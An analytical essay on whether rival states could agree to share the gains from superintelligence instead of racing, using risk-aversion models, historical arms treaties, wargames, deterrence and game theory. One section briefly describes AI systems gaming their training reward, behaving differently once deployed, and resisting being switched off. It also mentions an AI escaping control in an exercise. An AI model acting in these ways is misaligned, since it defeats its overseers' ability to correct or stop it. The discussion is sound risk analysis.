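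Two risk-neutral parties can also trade, provided they want resources in different circumstances. In another of Forethought's examples, Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is correct, in which case resources would do 100 times as much good. Ben values resources equally either way. Each starts with 50 units in both cases. They agree that Ben will give Ava all his units if the theory is correct, and Ava will give Ben 6 of hers if it is not. His expected utility rises from 50 to 50.4, and hers from 545 to about 1,040.

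Ava cannot do much better than this, because Ben has only 50 units to sell her. Forethought points out that the same limit applies to great powers of roughly equal wealth. However much one power cares about a particular future, trading with the other can do little more than double what it holds in that future.

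## Do states and their leaders behave as if they were risk-averse?

The case for a deal depends on at least one of the rivals being cautious. Counting the gambles governments have taken in the past doesn't by itself show how cautious they are, because a government can take a gamble without liking risk or refuse one for reasons other than caution.

### What a choice reveals about the chooser

Suppose two states each choose between racing for 10,000 units and accepting an even split. The first has logarithmic utility and a 95% chance of winning, so it will race. The second is risk-neutral and has a 40% chance, so the race is worth 4,000 units to it on average, and it will accept the 5,000 from the split. An observer judging by conduct would call the first state reckless and the second careful, even though the first is the risk-averse one.

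O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, found this mistake throughout the literature on war and crises. Scholars had called Britain and France risk-seeking because they intervened at Suez in 1956, and President Eisenhower cautious because he stayed out. But any decision-maker, cautious or bold, picks the option with the higher expected utility, and sometimes that is the uncertain one. O'Neill also noticed that most of the supposedly risky decisions in these studies had turned out badly, which makes it easy to confuse bad luck with a taste for risk. For example, a scholar might write about Kennedy's failed landing at the Bay of Pigs but not about his blockade of Cuba, which worked.

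As Fearon noted, an attitude to risk has meaning only relative to some measure. O'Neill objects, more fundamentally, that foreign policy often has no suitable measure. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty wants safety, prestige, prosperity and re-election, and nobody can say how many units apart two such outcomes are. The race model avoids this problem by assuming that everything a state wants can be measured in units of resources. That assumption is reasonable for working out what a cautious state should do, but it makes it hard to check whether a real state is cautious.

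O'Neill's first remedy is to compare decision-makers with each other instead of with a neutral standard. A researcher offers two people the same choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, and asks how likely success would have to be before they gambled. If they rank the outcomes similarly, the one who demands the higher probability is more risk-averse. This comparison requires no units. Psychologists have asked students whether a fictional character should give up a secure medical career for music, and management researchers have given executives fictitious memos from the boss. They found fairly stable differences between people, although someone who is bold with money may be timid about physical danger.

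One could also ask how likely victory in the AI race would have to be before a government refused a guaranteed even split. With the payoffs used here, a risk-neutral state would refuse if its chance of winning were above 50%, and a state with logarithmic utility would refuse only above about 92%.

A state's apparent attitude to risk depends partly on who makes the decision and how they vote. Suppose three ministers would reject a deal to split the prize, and race instead, if the chance of winning were above 55%, 70% and 95% respectively. If they decide by majority, their government will race whenever the chance is above 70%. If someone with a threshold of 60% replaces the most cautious minister, the government's threshold falls to 60%, although the other two ministers haven't changed their minds.

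### How people choose when they are losing

The best evidence about attitudes to risk comes from studies of individuals. In a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80% of participants preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the same amounts were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. Most participants were risk-averse about gains, giving up 200 pounds on average for certainty, but risk-seeking about losses, accepting an average loss 200 pounds larger for a chance to lose nothing.

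Kahneman and Tversky explained this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. That point is often what they have now, but it can also be what they expected or feel entitled to. Losses hurt more than equal gains please, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. As a result, people are cautious about gains but willing to gamble to avoid losses. In a study published in 2020, researchers repeated the 1979 experiments with 4,098 people in 19 countries, and nearly all the original findings held up, although some were weaker.

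The reference point can shift with a change of wording. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. 72% chose the safe programme when told that it would save 200 people. Only 22% chose it when told that 400 would die under it, which is the same outcome.

Experiments on serving politicians give no reason to think that they are free of the usual biases in decision-making. In 2018 Lior Sheffer and colleagues published experiments comparing politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with ordinary citizens. The wording of a choice strongly affected how much risk the politicians took. They were also more inclined than the citizens to keep putting resources into a failing project because of what they had already spent on it. A smaller study of 46 Dutch members of parliament, by Jona Linde and Barbara Vis,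 found that their choices broadly fitted prospect theory. None of the politicians in these studies was deciding on war or peace.

What would prospect theory mean for the race? In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman published typical numbers for it. If *x* is the distance from the reference point, then

value of a gain = *x*^0.88

value of a loss = −2.25 × *x*^0.88

People also misjudge probabilities, treating an even chance as about 42% for a gain and 45% for a loss. Under these numbers, the appeal of the even-odds race depends heavily on what each side compares its outcome with.

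| Reference point | Each side's minimum at even odds | Surplus as share of total |
|---|---|---|
| What it has today (10 units) | 3,720 | 26% |
| An even split (5,000 units) | 3,890 | 22% |
| Total victory (10,000 units) | 5,920 | No deal possible |

A side that believes it is entitled to total victory sees every possible deal as a loss. An even split would mean a certain loss of 5,000 units, and it would rather gamble on equal chances of losing 9,999 units or losing nothing. If both sides think like this, their combined demands exceed what there is to divide.

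The other two rows also leave less of the prize to bargain over than the logarithm, which left 98%. A utility function with a power of 0.88 is close to a straight line, so even people who are cautious about gains would want a large part of so big a prize. The exact figures are no more reliable than the household estimates of gamma, because the experiments behind them used modest sums. But the experiments don't show that people have logarithmic utility over such a large range.

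A side that believes it is falling behind could be especially hard to reach a deal with. Suppose it expected to end up level with its rival, so that its reference point is 5,000 units, but now has only a 10% chance of winning. With logarithmic utility it would accept as little as 2.5 units. With the 1992 numbers it would demand about 1,710, because anything below 5,000 feels like a loss and because people give small chances too much weight. It would therefore refuse 1,000 units, the expected value of its 10% chance, which any risk-averse state should accept. Some deals would still be possible, since a frontrunner with the same reference point would settle for about 6,410 units, but the surplus would be 19% of the prize instead of the 60% under logarithmic utility.

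Political scientists have applied this reasoning to real crises. Berejikian's *A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence* (2002) accepts much of the standard account of how threats restrain a rival, but assumes that leaders choose as prospect theory describes rather than with perfect rationality. O'Neill reports that even Jack Levy, a leading advocate of the theory in international relations, worried that laboratory choices are much simpler than the ones national leaders face. It is also hard to identify the reference point in any actual case. Nobody has measured whether officials in Beijing compare a possible deal with China's position today, with parity or with something better, and two officials in the same ministry may differ.

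A negotiator can still try to influence how leaders see a deal. The deal has a better chance if the negotiator presents it as making both countries hundreds of times richer than they are now, rather than as giving up half the world.

### When the leader's stakes differ from the country's

Leaders can also gamble for reasons that have nothing to do with psychology. In *Political Bias and War* (2007), the economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli compared a leader's potential gains and losses from war with those of the country as a whole. A leader who gets a large part of the spoils but bears little of the harm is biased towards war. If neither leader is biased and agreements are enforceable, one country can always pay the other enough to prevent a war, but if the bias is strong enough, no payment can prevent it.

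The political scientists Hein Goemans and Mark Fey made a related argument two years later in *Risky but Rational*. They showed that war can be an attractive gamble for a leader who does not particularly like risk, because of how political institutions reward success and punish failure.

Here is how this could happen in the AI race. Two countries have an even chance of winning, and one offers the other an even split. For a country with logarithmic utility, the split is worth 3.70 and the race only 2, so it should accept without much thought. But suppose that its leader is unpopular and cares only about staying in power. Victory in the race would give the leader a 95% chance of doing so and defeat a 5% chance. If the leader signs the deal, rivals at home will call it a surrender, and the chance of survival will be 30%. These figures are invented, but they are not outlandish. The leader's chance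 of staying in power after choosing to race is

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 5% = 50%

which is much better than 30%. This leader would race whenever the country had more than a 28% chance of winning, while the country should prefer the split until its chance reached 92%.

A country that loses the race loses nearly everything it might have had. But for a leader who would probably be removed from office after either defeat or a deal, defeat is only somewhat worse than signing, which gives that leader an incentive to race. A secure leader would have the opposite incentive. A leader with an 80% chance of staying in power after signing would prefer the deal unless the chance of winning the race was above 83%. So a deal's popularity at home matters as well as its terms, and a weak government may be unable to accept an offer that a strong one would welcome.

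Dictators could be either bolder or more cautious than elected leaders. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to protect a dictator from coups and revolts, which would make victory extremely valuable to a dictator who fears them. But losing power is also more dangerous for a dictator, who may be imprisoned or killed, than for an elected president, who can usually retire.

Jackson and Morelli argue that a country may do well to choose a somewhat biased leader, because someone who is eager to fight can get better terms from the other side. Choosing a hawkish government might therefore be a bargaining tactic rather than a sign that the country wants to race. But if both countries use this tactic, they could end up with leaders so hawkish that no deal would satisfy both.

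### The Washington Naval Treaty

In a few arms races, a government with a good chance of winning had to choose between competing and settling. In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were beginning an expensive contest to build battleships. Congress had approved sixteen new battleships and battlecruisers in 1916, and American industry could outbuild anyone. If all three countries had kept building, the United States would probably have had the most powerful fleet in the world within a few years.

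In November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap thirty American battleships and battlecruisers, fifteen of them still under construction. He also named the ships he wanted the British and Japanese to give up. The treaty of February 1922 limited the three countries' total battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller allowances for France and Italy, and stopped nearly all new battleship construction for ten years.

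This looks like how a cautious frontrunner would behave. The ratio gave the United States 62.5% of its combined tonnage with Japan. If a deal offered the same share of the prize in the AI race, a risk-neutral state would accept it only if its chance of winning was below 62.5%, while a state with logarithmic utility would accept it at any chance up to about 95%.

But the American decision has other explanations that fit at least as well. The United States could have won the race, but Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships and taxpayers would have been hard to persuade. A building race also wastes money whoever wins, and in Fearon's model that waste is enough to make risk-neutral rivals settle. The prize was smaller than in a winner-take-all race, since a country that came second in battleships still had its territory, its economy and most of its navy. Cheating was also difficult, because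 a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide.

Japan's choice is better evidence for the model, because Japan was the laggard. Its navy was already taking about a third of the national budget, and Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who led the delegation, judged that an unlimited race against American industry would leave Japan worse off than accepting 60% of the American tonnage. He also obtained a promise from the United States and Britain not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific, which the tonnage figures don't show. The Americans knew how far they could push him, because their codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams.

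Many Japanese naval officers never accepted the result. They had set their minds on 70%, and treated 60% as a humiliation rather than as a gain over what a race would have brought. Prospect theory would predict this, although officers also had professional reasons to want more ships. Their faction grew stronger over the next decade, and at the end of 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

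### The Baruch Plan

The second case ended in refusal. In June 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, though it had only about nine. Its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect every country. The United States would destroy its bombs once the system was working. Any country that broke the rules would be punished, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

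Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban nuclear weapons and destroy the existing ones before discussing controls. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

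We cannot safely conclude that a frontrunner is very cautious just because it offers to give up a monopoly, or that a laggard is very bold just because it turns the offer down. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until it was satisfied with the controls, and would have kept the knowledge of how to make more afterwards, so it was risking much less than it seemed to be. Some historians also doubt that Baruch expected Moscow to agree.

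Stalin may not have seen his refusal as a gamble. Soviet spies had supplied detailed information about the American bomb, and his scientists were already working on their own. A laggard that expects to catch up in a few years should demand far more than one that expects to lose for good. Accepting the deal would also have meant letting foreign inspectors into a closed society, under an authority in which the United States and its friends would have had a majority. If Stalin thought this threatened his regime's survival, even a very risk-averse leader would have refused, like the state in the earlier threshold model that rejects any offer too small to keep it independent.

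Two cases can't settle whether states are risk-averse, and someone could choose two others to argue the opposite. But they suggest looking first at a deal's terms and whether each side can verify that the others are complying. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 left every major party able to defend itself, and each could count the others' ships. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the weaker side would have had to stop first and trust the stronger one to follow. These differences explain the outcomes at least as well as any difference in attitudes to risk.

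### What players do in simulated AI races

No government has yet had to choose between an all-out race to superintelligence and a detailed deal, but people have made that choice in games. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that a group of academics has been developing since 2019, participants play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 AI race simulation games over four years. Races between the players tended to make the simulated world less stable, and cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did problems in making them last. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the project supports a growing fear that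 runaway competition will lead to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology.

So the players did not consistently choose either to race or to make a deal. It is hard to conclude more, because the paper relies largely on what the facilitators remember and think important, and the games were designed to teach people about AI rather than to measure their attitude to risk. The players also faced no real consequences if China won.

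The think tank RAND has run a more tightly controlled series of exercises. In each, ten to sixteen people spend two hours working through two stages of a crisis, usually playing senior officials who advise the American president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company reports that it has reached what it considers AGI and asks the government for support.

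The players disagreed about how to respond. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted more aggressive action, even if this meant cutting short the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Players who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

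They all faced the same crisis and differed mainly in what they believed about AGI. Someone who thinks second place means permanent defeat can recommend a crash programme without liking risk, and may see it as the safe option. Two equally cautious advisers could therefore give a president opposite advice. In a companion report, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a similar pattern in a RAND exercise about a huge cyberattack. Players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system that had escaped human control.

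The exercises give less evidence about whether a deal could be reached. In Two Moonshots, the players advised only one of the two governments, so they could recommend an understanding with China but not learn what China would demand in return. Those who favoured an understanding were also motivated by the danger AI poses to everyone, which the simple model of the race leaves out.

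## Would the winner really take everything?

Much of the case for a deal depends on the loser of the race keeping only 1 unit out of about 10,000. If the winner instead gets *W* and the loser keeps *L*, then with logarithmic utility and even odds

each side's minimum = √(*W* × *L*)

surplus = *W* + *L* − 2√(*W* × *L*) = (√*W* − √*L*)²

The surplus is zero if the winner and loser end up equal, and it grows as the gap between their outcomes widens. In the table below, the total is always 10,000 units and only the way the race divides it changes.

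| Winner gets | Loser keeps | Each side's minimum at even odds | Surplus | Highest chance of winning at which a side accepts an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,999 | 1 | 100 | 9,800 | 92% |
| 9,900 | 100 | 995 | 8,010 | 85% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 73% |
| 6,000 | 4,000 | 4,899 | 202 | 55% |

A deal offers less advantage over racing when the loser of the race would keep more. In the original example, inspections and other safeguards could cost up to 98% of the prize before a deal became worse than racing. If the loser kept 4,000 units, that limit would fall to about 2%. Unequal rivals would also be harder to satisfy. A frontrunner with a 90% chance of winning would demand 3,981 units if the loser kept only 1, but 7,225 if the loser kept 1,000. The laggard's minimum would rise from 2.5 units to 1,246.

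A country could lose the race and still keep its independence, though it might get very little of the new wealth. Some work on the race assumes a more complete victory. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race, assumes that the winner would dominate the loser in every domain and that the loser could not retaliate.

### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

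The United States and China both have nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it stopped a nuclear power from credibly threatening to retaliate. Fearon, whose model of bargaining and war appeared earlier, doubts that AI could do this and explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

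North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea give up its own. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so a richer and better-armed rival can no longer count on conquering that country. Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war can prevail.

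AI would change this only if it made possible a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence. A disarming strike must destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stores before the enemy can use any of them. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, and nobody can rehearse them against the real target. Fearon therefore doubts that even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

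This matters because the attacker would need to be extremely confident. Let *q* be the chance that the strike succeeds, *V* the value of victory and *D* the harm that retaliation would do. Leaving aside the cost of the attack itself, striking is worthwhile only if

*q* × *V* > (1 − *q*) × *D*

If retaliation would do a hundred times as much harm as victory is worth, *q* must be above 99%.

Missile defence has a different weakness, because an enemy can go around it. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys can overwhelm interceptors. Even if AI made missile defence perfect, an enemy could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country, much as traffickers smuggle drugs, or send them to its ports in underwater drones. Many of these countermeasures don't require advanced AI.

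Fearon concedes that he does not know what anyone could do if AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, or the people who operate its weapons. He considers such mind control fanciful, and adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems in a world that had it. He also accepts that a lead in AI could decide a fight over territory that a nuclear power does not regard as vital.

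### What a large lead might change

Pimpale (2026) makes the most concrete case against Fearon's conclusion in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that nuclear deterrents have survived because defeating them costs too much, not because it is physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. If AI cut the leader's price for an interceptor to $100,000 while the laggard still paid $1 million for each missile, the leader would have the advantage. The laggard could build more missiles, but the leader could counter each one for less than it cost to build.

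Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. The leading country might then be able to afford radar satellites that detect the wakes of submarines, underwater drones that follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. If the interceptors worked well, its first strike would no longer have to destroy every enemy weapon.

The tenfold saving looks optimistic. Pimpale's evidence includes the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend about 50% to 70% of their money on research, engineering and administration. If AI did all of that for free, their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from factory work and components, although Pimpale points out that much of the price of a component is for research and testing. Even with cheaper equipment, nobody could rehearse the attack. A single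 missile submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could be disastrous.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who have written about AI and deterrence for *Foreign Affairs*, put more weight on speed. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, they said that deterrence would probably survive if threatened countries had time to respond with decoys, better-protected submarines and other countermeasures. But if AI improved within months and governments took years to adapt, there could be a dangerous period in between. A threatened country might not even notice, because its rival could suddenly get much better at analysing intelligence it already collects, which would be far easier to hide than filling the oceans with new sensors.

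The blog post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence buys time, which helps only a country that can use it. China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its deterrent, so the post concludes that the United States probably could not disarm it. Russia can barely compete in AI, and might become so poor by comparison that nuclear weapons were its only source of influence left. The leading country could also demand one concession at a time, each too small to justify a nuclear war. This strategy seriously challenges Fearon's view because it does not require a first strike, but it is hard to predict which demand would go too far.

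A country that could dominate its rival might also choose not to. The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to subdue the Soviet Union. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would almost certainly let a country achieve its aims against any rival, from an overwhelming one, which would let it do so with almost no harm to itself. If a few Chinese missiles survived, the United States might be sure of winning and still lose several cities. Power also does not always produce obedience, as Mateusz observes of the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq.

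Fearon's position seems stronger for the United States and China, unless one of them gains a very large lead very quickly. The loser would probably remain independent, because nuclear weapons protect a country's territory and government, but they don't give it a share of new wealth.

### Winning by growing faster

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a country could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. At present, large and small economies can grow at the same percentage rate for decades, which leaves their relative sizes unchanged. If AI could do all human work, a country could turn its output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce still more output. Its growth rate would then rise with its size. If *Y*₀ is its output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant, its output at time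 *t* is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

Suppose one economy starts 1.5 times as large as another and both follow this formula. The larger one is 6 times as large as its rival when it has grown tenfold, and 51 times as large when it has grown a hundredfold.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could together outgrow it unless AI first raised its share above half. Forethought considers such a rise plausible.

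Copying is a bigger obstacle. A leader has to invent new technologies, but its rivals can imitate them, as Japan and China did while catching up with richer countries in the twentieth century. The leader's companies would also want to sell abroad. If an American AI taught German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, for example, the robots would be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. CNAS is similarly cautious, because a country with AGI would still have to find uses for it that were cheaper than the alternatives.

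Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models the conditions under which an early lead becomes permanent. In the model, a leader and a follower have gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and their computing hardware. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Imitation and the follower's own investment tend to close the gaps. Sytsma calls the lead a decisive economic advantage if the gaps widen by themselves and the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter.

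When hardware is plentiful, one condition for this is

*β* × *ρ* > *m* × *n*

Here *β* (beta) measures how much wider use improves AI, and *ρ* (rho) measures how much better AI widens its use. *m* and *n* are the yearly rates at which the gaps in quality and use would otherwise close. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9, and *m* and *n* are both 0.2. The product *βρ* is then 0.81 and *mn* is only 0.04, so the leader pulls away even though imitation is fast. The leader also pulls away if its AI is good enough at improving AI for the quality gap to grow by itself, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion.

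Since nobody knows the real values, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with numbers drawn from wide ranges and head starts of 3 to 24 months. In about a fifth of the runs, the forces that close gaps were stronger than the forces that widen them. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. In the rest, the lead reinforced itself but grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from three months to two years raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%.

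These shares depend on the chosen range of inputs, so they can't be read as probabilities. That range produced an intelligence explosion in about five of every eight runs, and 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap had one. Only about one in twenty of the runs without an explosion reached that gap. The model also assumes that AI can replace all human labour, that nobody loses control of it, and that imitation does not speed up as the gap grows. If imitation did speed up, the gap could become very large but would eventually stop growing. Sytsma adds that even a decisive economic advantage would not by itself allow a country to coerce others.

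Sytsma also tested whether a follower could avoid a hundredfold gap by acting when the leader was already five times as rich. A broad, medium-strength effort to slow the leader's AI progress and restrict its hardware succeeded in about 68% of runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6% of runs with one.

If the winner of the race is 100 times as rich as the loser, it has 9,901 of the 10,000 units and the loser has 99. At even odds, each side should accept about 990 units, which leaves a surplus of 80% of the prize. If the winner is only 30% richer, the surplus is less than 1%. So even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, the value of a deal depends heavily on whether AI can rapidly improve itself and how well a leader could prevent copying.

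### What leaders believe about losing

Governments will choose between a deal and a race based on what they expect, and they may be wrong. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than its actual power. He says a government that expected to lose everything might attack its rival's AI projects, much as desperation led Japan into a disastrous war in 1941. But he thinks China's leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then copy it.

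Nobody knows which of these attitudes will prevail in Beijing. Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that leaders can picture a nuclear war much more easily than a world in which a rival has won the AI race, which may make them less willing to take nuclear risks to stop a rival from winning.

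A false belief can make a deal easier to reach. Suppose the winner would get 6,000 units and the loser 4,000, but both governments think the winner would get 9,999. If they knew the truth, each would insist on at least 4,899 units, and only a nearly even split would satisfy both. Because they fear losing almost everything, each will settle for 100, as in the original example.

The danger can affect governments even if they aren't convinced of it. If each government sees a 10% chance that the winner would get 9,999 units and a 90% chance that it would get 6,000, the minimum each would accept falls from 4,899 to about 3,320. The surplus rises from 2% of the prize to 34%. If each government thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, the surplus is 86%. A cautious government can therefore find a deal very attractive while thinking Fearon is probably right.

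If only one side fears that the loser would get almost nothing, its rival can exploit that fear. A government certain that the loser would get 1 unit would accept an offer of 100, even if losing would actually leave it with 4,000. A government therefore has a reason to seem relaxed about losing, whatever it privately thinks.

Fear of losing nearly everything also makes war more tempting when no deal is available. A laggard with a 10% chance of winning values the race at only 2.5 units if it expects the loser to keep 1, so it would prefer a war that left it with 100. If it expected the loser to keep 4,000 units and the winner to get 6,000, it would value the race at about 4,170 and have no reason to start that war. Persuading leaders that they could live with losing would remove much of the gain from a deal, but it would also make going without one much safer.

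## What changes if the race could end in disaster for both?

The analysis so far assumes that the race has a winner, but it could ruin both sides if the winning state loses control of its AI system. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that earlier arms races had no equivalent of this danger. Developers train AI systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, but a system can find unintended ways to earn the reward, and one that behaves well in training may behave differently in use. A superintelligence could do great harm without being hostile. It might use up resources that people need, and it would have a strong reason to stop anyone from switching it off. A race makes losing control more likely because each side has less time for safety research and more reason to skip it.

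### A race with a 15% chance of ruin

Suppose that racing has a 15% chance of ruining both sides and that a deal has none. For a risk-neutral state, ruin means ending up with zero units, so the even-odds race is now worth

0.85 × (0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 4,250

units instead of 5,000. The two sides together need about 8,500, which leaves a surplus of about 1,500. Neither side dislikes risk, so the whole surplus comes from saving the 15% of the prize that racing would destroy on average. In Fearon's model of war, the harm done by fighting makes room for a settlement in the same way.

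The logarithm breaks down here, because its value at zero is minus infinity. A state with logarithmic utility would refuse any gamble with even a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin. No government behaves like this, and nuclear powers live with some chance of annihilation every year. The calculation therefore needs a small positive number to stand for ruin. If ruin counts as 0.001 units, it has a utility of −3, and the expected utility of the race is

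0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × (−3) = 1.25

The sure amount with that utility is about 18 units, down from 100.

The 0.001 expresses how much worse ruin is than defeat, not a physical quantity, since a ruined state has nothing. Victory is 4 points better than defeat, and ruin is 3 points worse. People disagree strongly about this comparison. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk an atomic test that might destroy humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which Rendall and colleagues recall, expresses the opposite ranking.

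| Value given to ruin | Minimum at even odds | Minimum with a 99% chance of winning if no disaster happens |
|---|---|---|
| No chance of ruin | 100 | 9,120 |
| 1 unit (no worse than defeat) | 50 | 2,323 |
| 0.001 units | 18 | 824 |
| A millionth of a unit | 6 | 292 |
| A trillionth of a unit | 0.8 | 37 |

At even odds, the risk of disaster adds little to the case for a deal, because the surplus from a deal was already 98% of the prize without it. The risk matters far more when one side is well ahead. Without it, a frontrunner with a 99% chance of winning would demand nine-tenths of the total. With it, and with ruin valued at 0.001 units, the frontrunner would accept less than a tenth, and the surplus rises from 9% of the prize to 92%. A state certain to beat its rival could still lose control of the AI. Even if ruin were no worse than defeat, it would accept about 2,500 units, so it would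 prefer an even split to racing.

The danger could also make a permanent ban, which would leave each state with its present 10 units, more attractive than the race. Whether it does depends on the value assigned to ruin, which nobody can measure. At even odds, a state with logarithmic utility would value the race at 18 units if ruin counted as 0.001 units, so it would still race. If ruin counted as a millionth of a unit, the state would value the race at only 6 units and prefer the ban.

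The risk of disaster favours a deal only to the extent that the deal reduces that risk. A deal that shares the benefits of advanced AI still requires someone to build it, and building it may not be safe either. If the deal carried a 5% chance of ruin, each side's minimum at even odds would rise from 18 units to 30. If the deal were as dangerous as the race, the minimum would return to 100.

### The choice between racing and holding back

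In most formal models of this danger, rivals choose whether to race or slow down, rather than how to divide the prize. This work began with *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which competing teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. Their choices, and so the chance of a disaster, depend on how capable the teams are, how hostile they are to each other and what they know about each other's progress.

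*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), uses four numbers to model a race between two countries. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into safety. One of them is certain to build AGI first. The winner gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer harm *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

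Accelerating while the rival keeps to the baseline raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, and being first is worth *A* − *B* more than being second. The gain from accelerating is therefore

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*)

and a country should compare this with *c*. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. The table shows what happens when the cost is below and above this figure.

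| | Payoff if *c* = 1 | Payoff if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 each | 6 each |
| Accelerating alone | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Keeping to the baseline while the rival accelerates | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

With a cost of 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 5, although both would get 6 if they held back. With a cost of 3, they are in a coordination game. Each does better by matching the other, so mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

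In this model, holding back alone is never worthwhile, however large the cost of disaster. Once the rival accelerates, both countries face the danger anyway, and holding back only reduces a country's chance of being first. With a cost of 3, a country gains 1.4 by holding back if its rival does the same and loses 1.6 if it doesn't, so it should hold back only if it is at least 53% confident its rival will too. The confidence it needs is 1.6 divided by the cost, *c*, so a cost of 16 would lower it to 10%.

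That result assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues mention that it could add to the danger, but they don't work out what would follow. Suppose one racer reduces each country's payoff by 1 and two racers reduce it by 3. A country facing an accelerating rival would then get 3.4 by holding back and only 3 by joining in. It would still get 6.6 by accelerating while the rival held back, so each country would want to commit to racing first and force the other to hold back. Game theorists call this chicken, and it could be more dangerous than a coordination game because both countries might commit at once.

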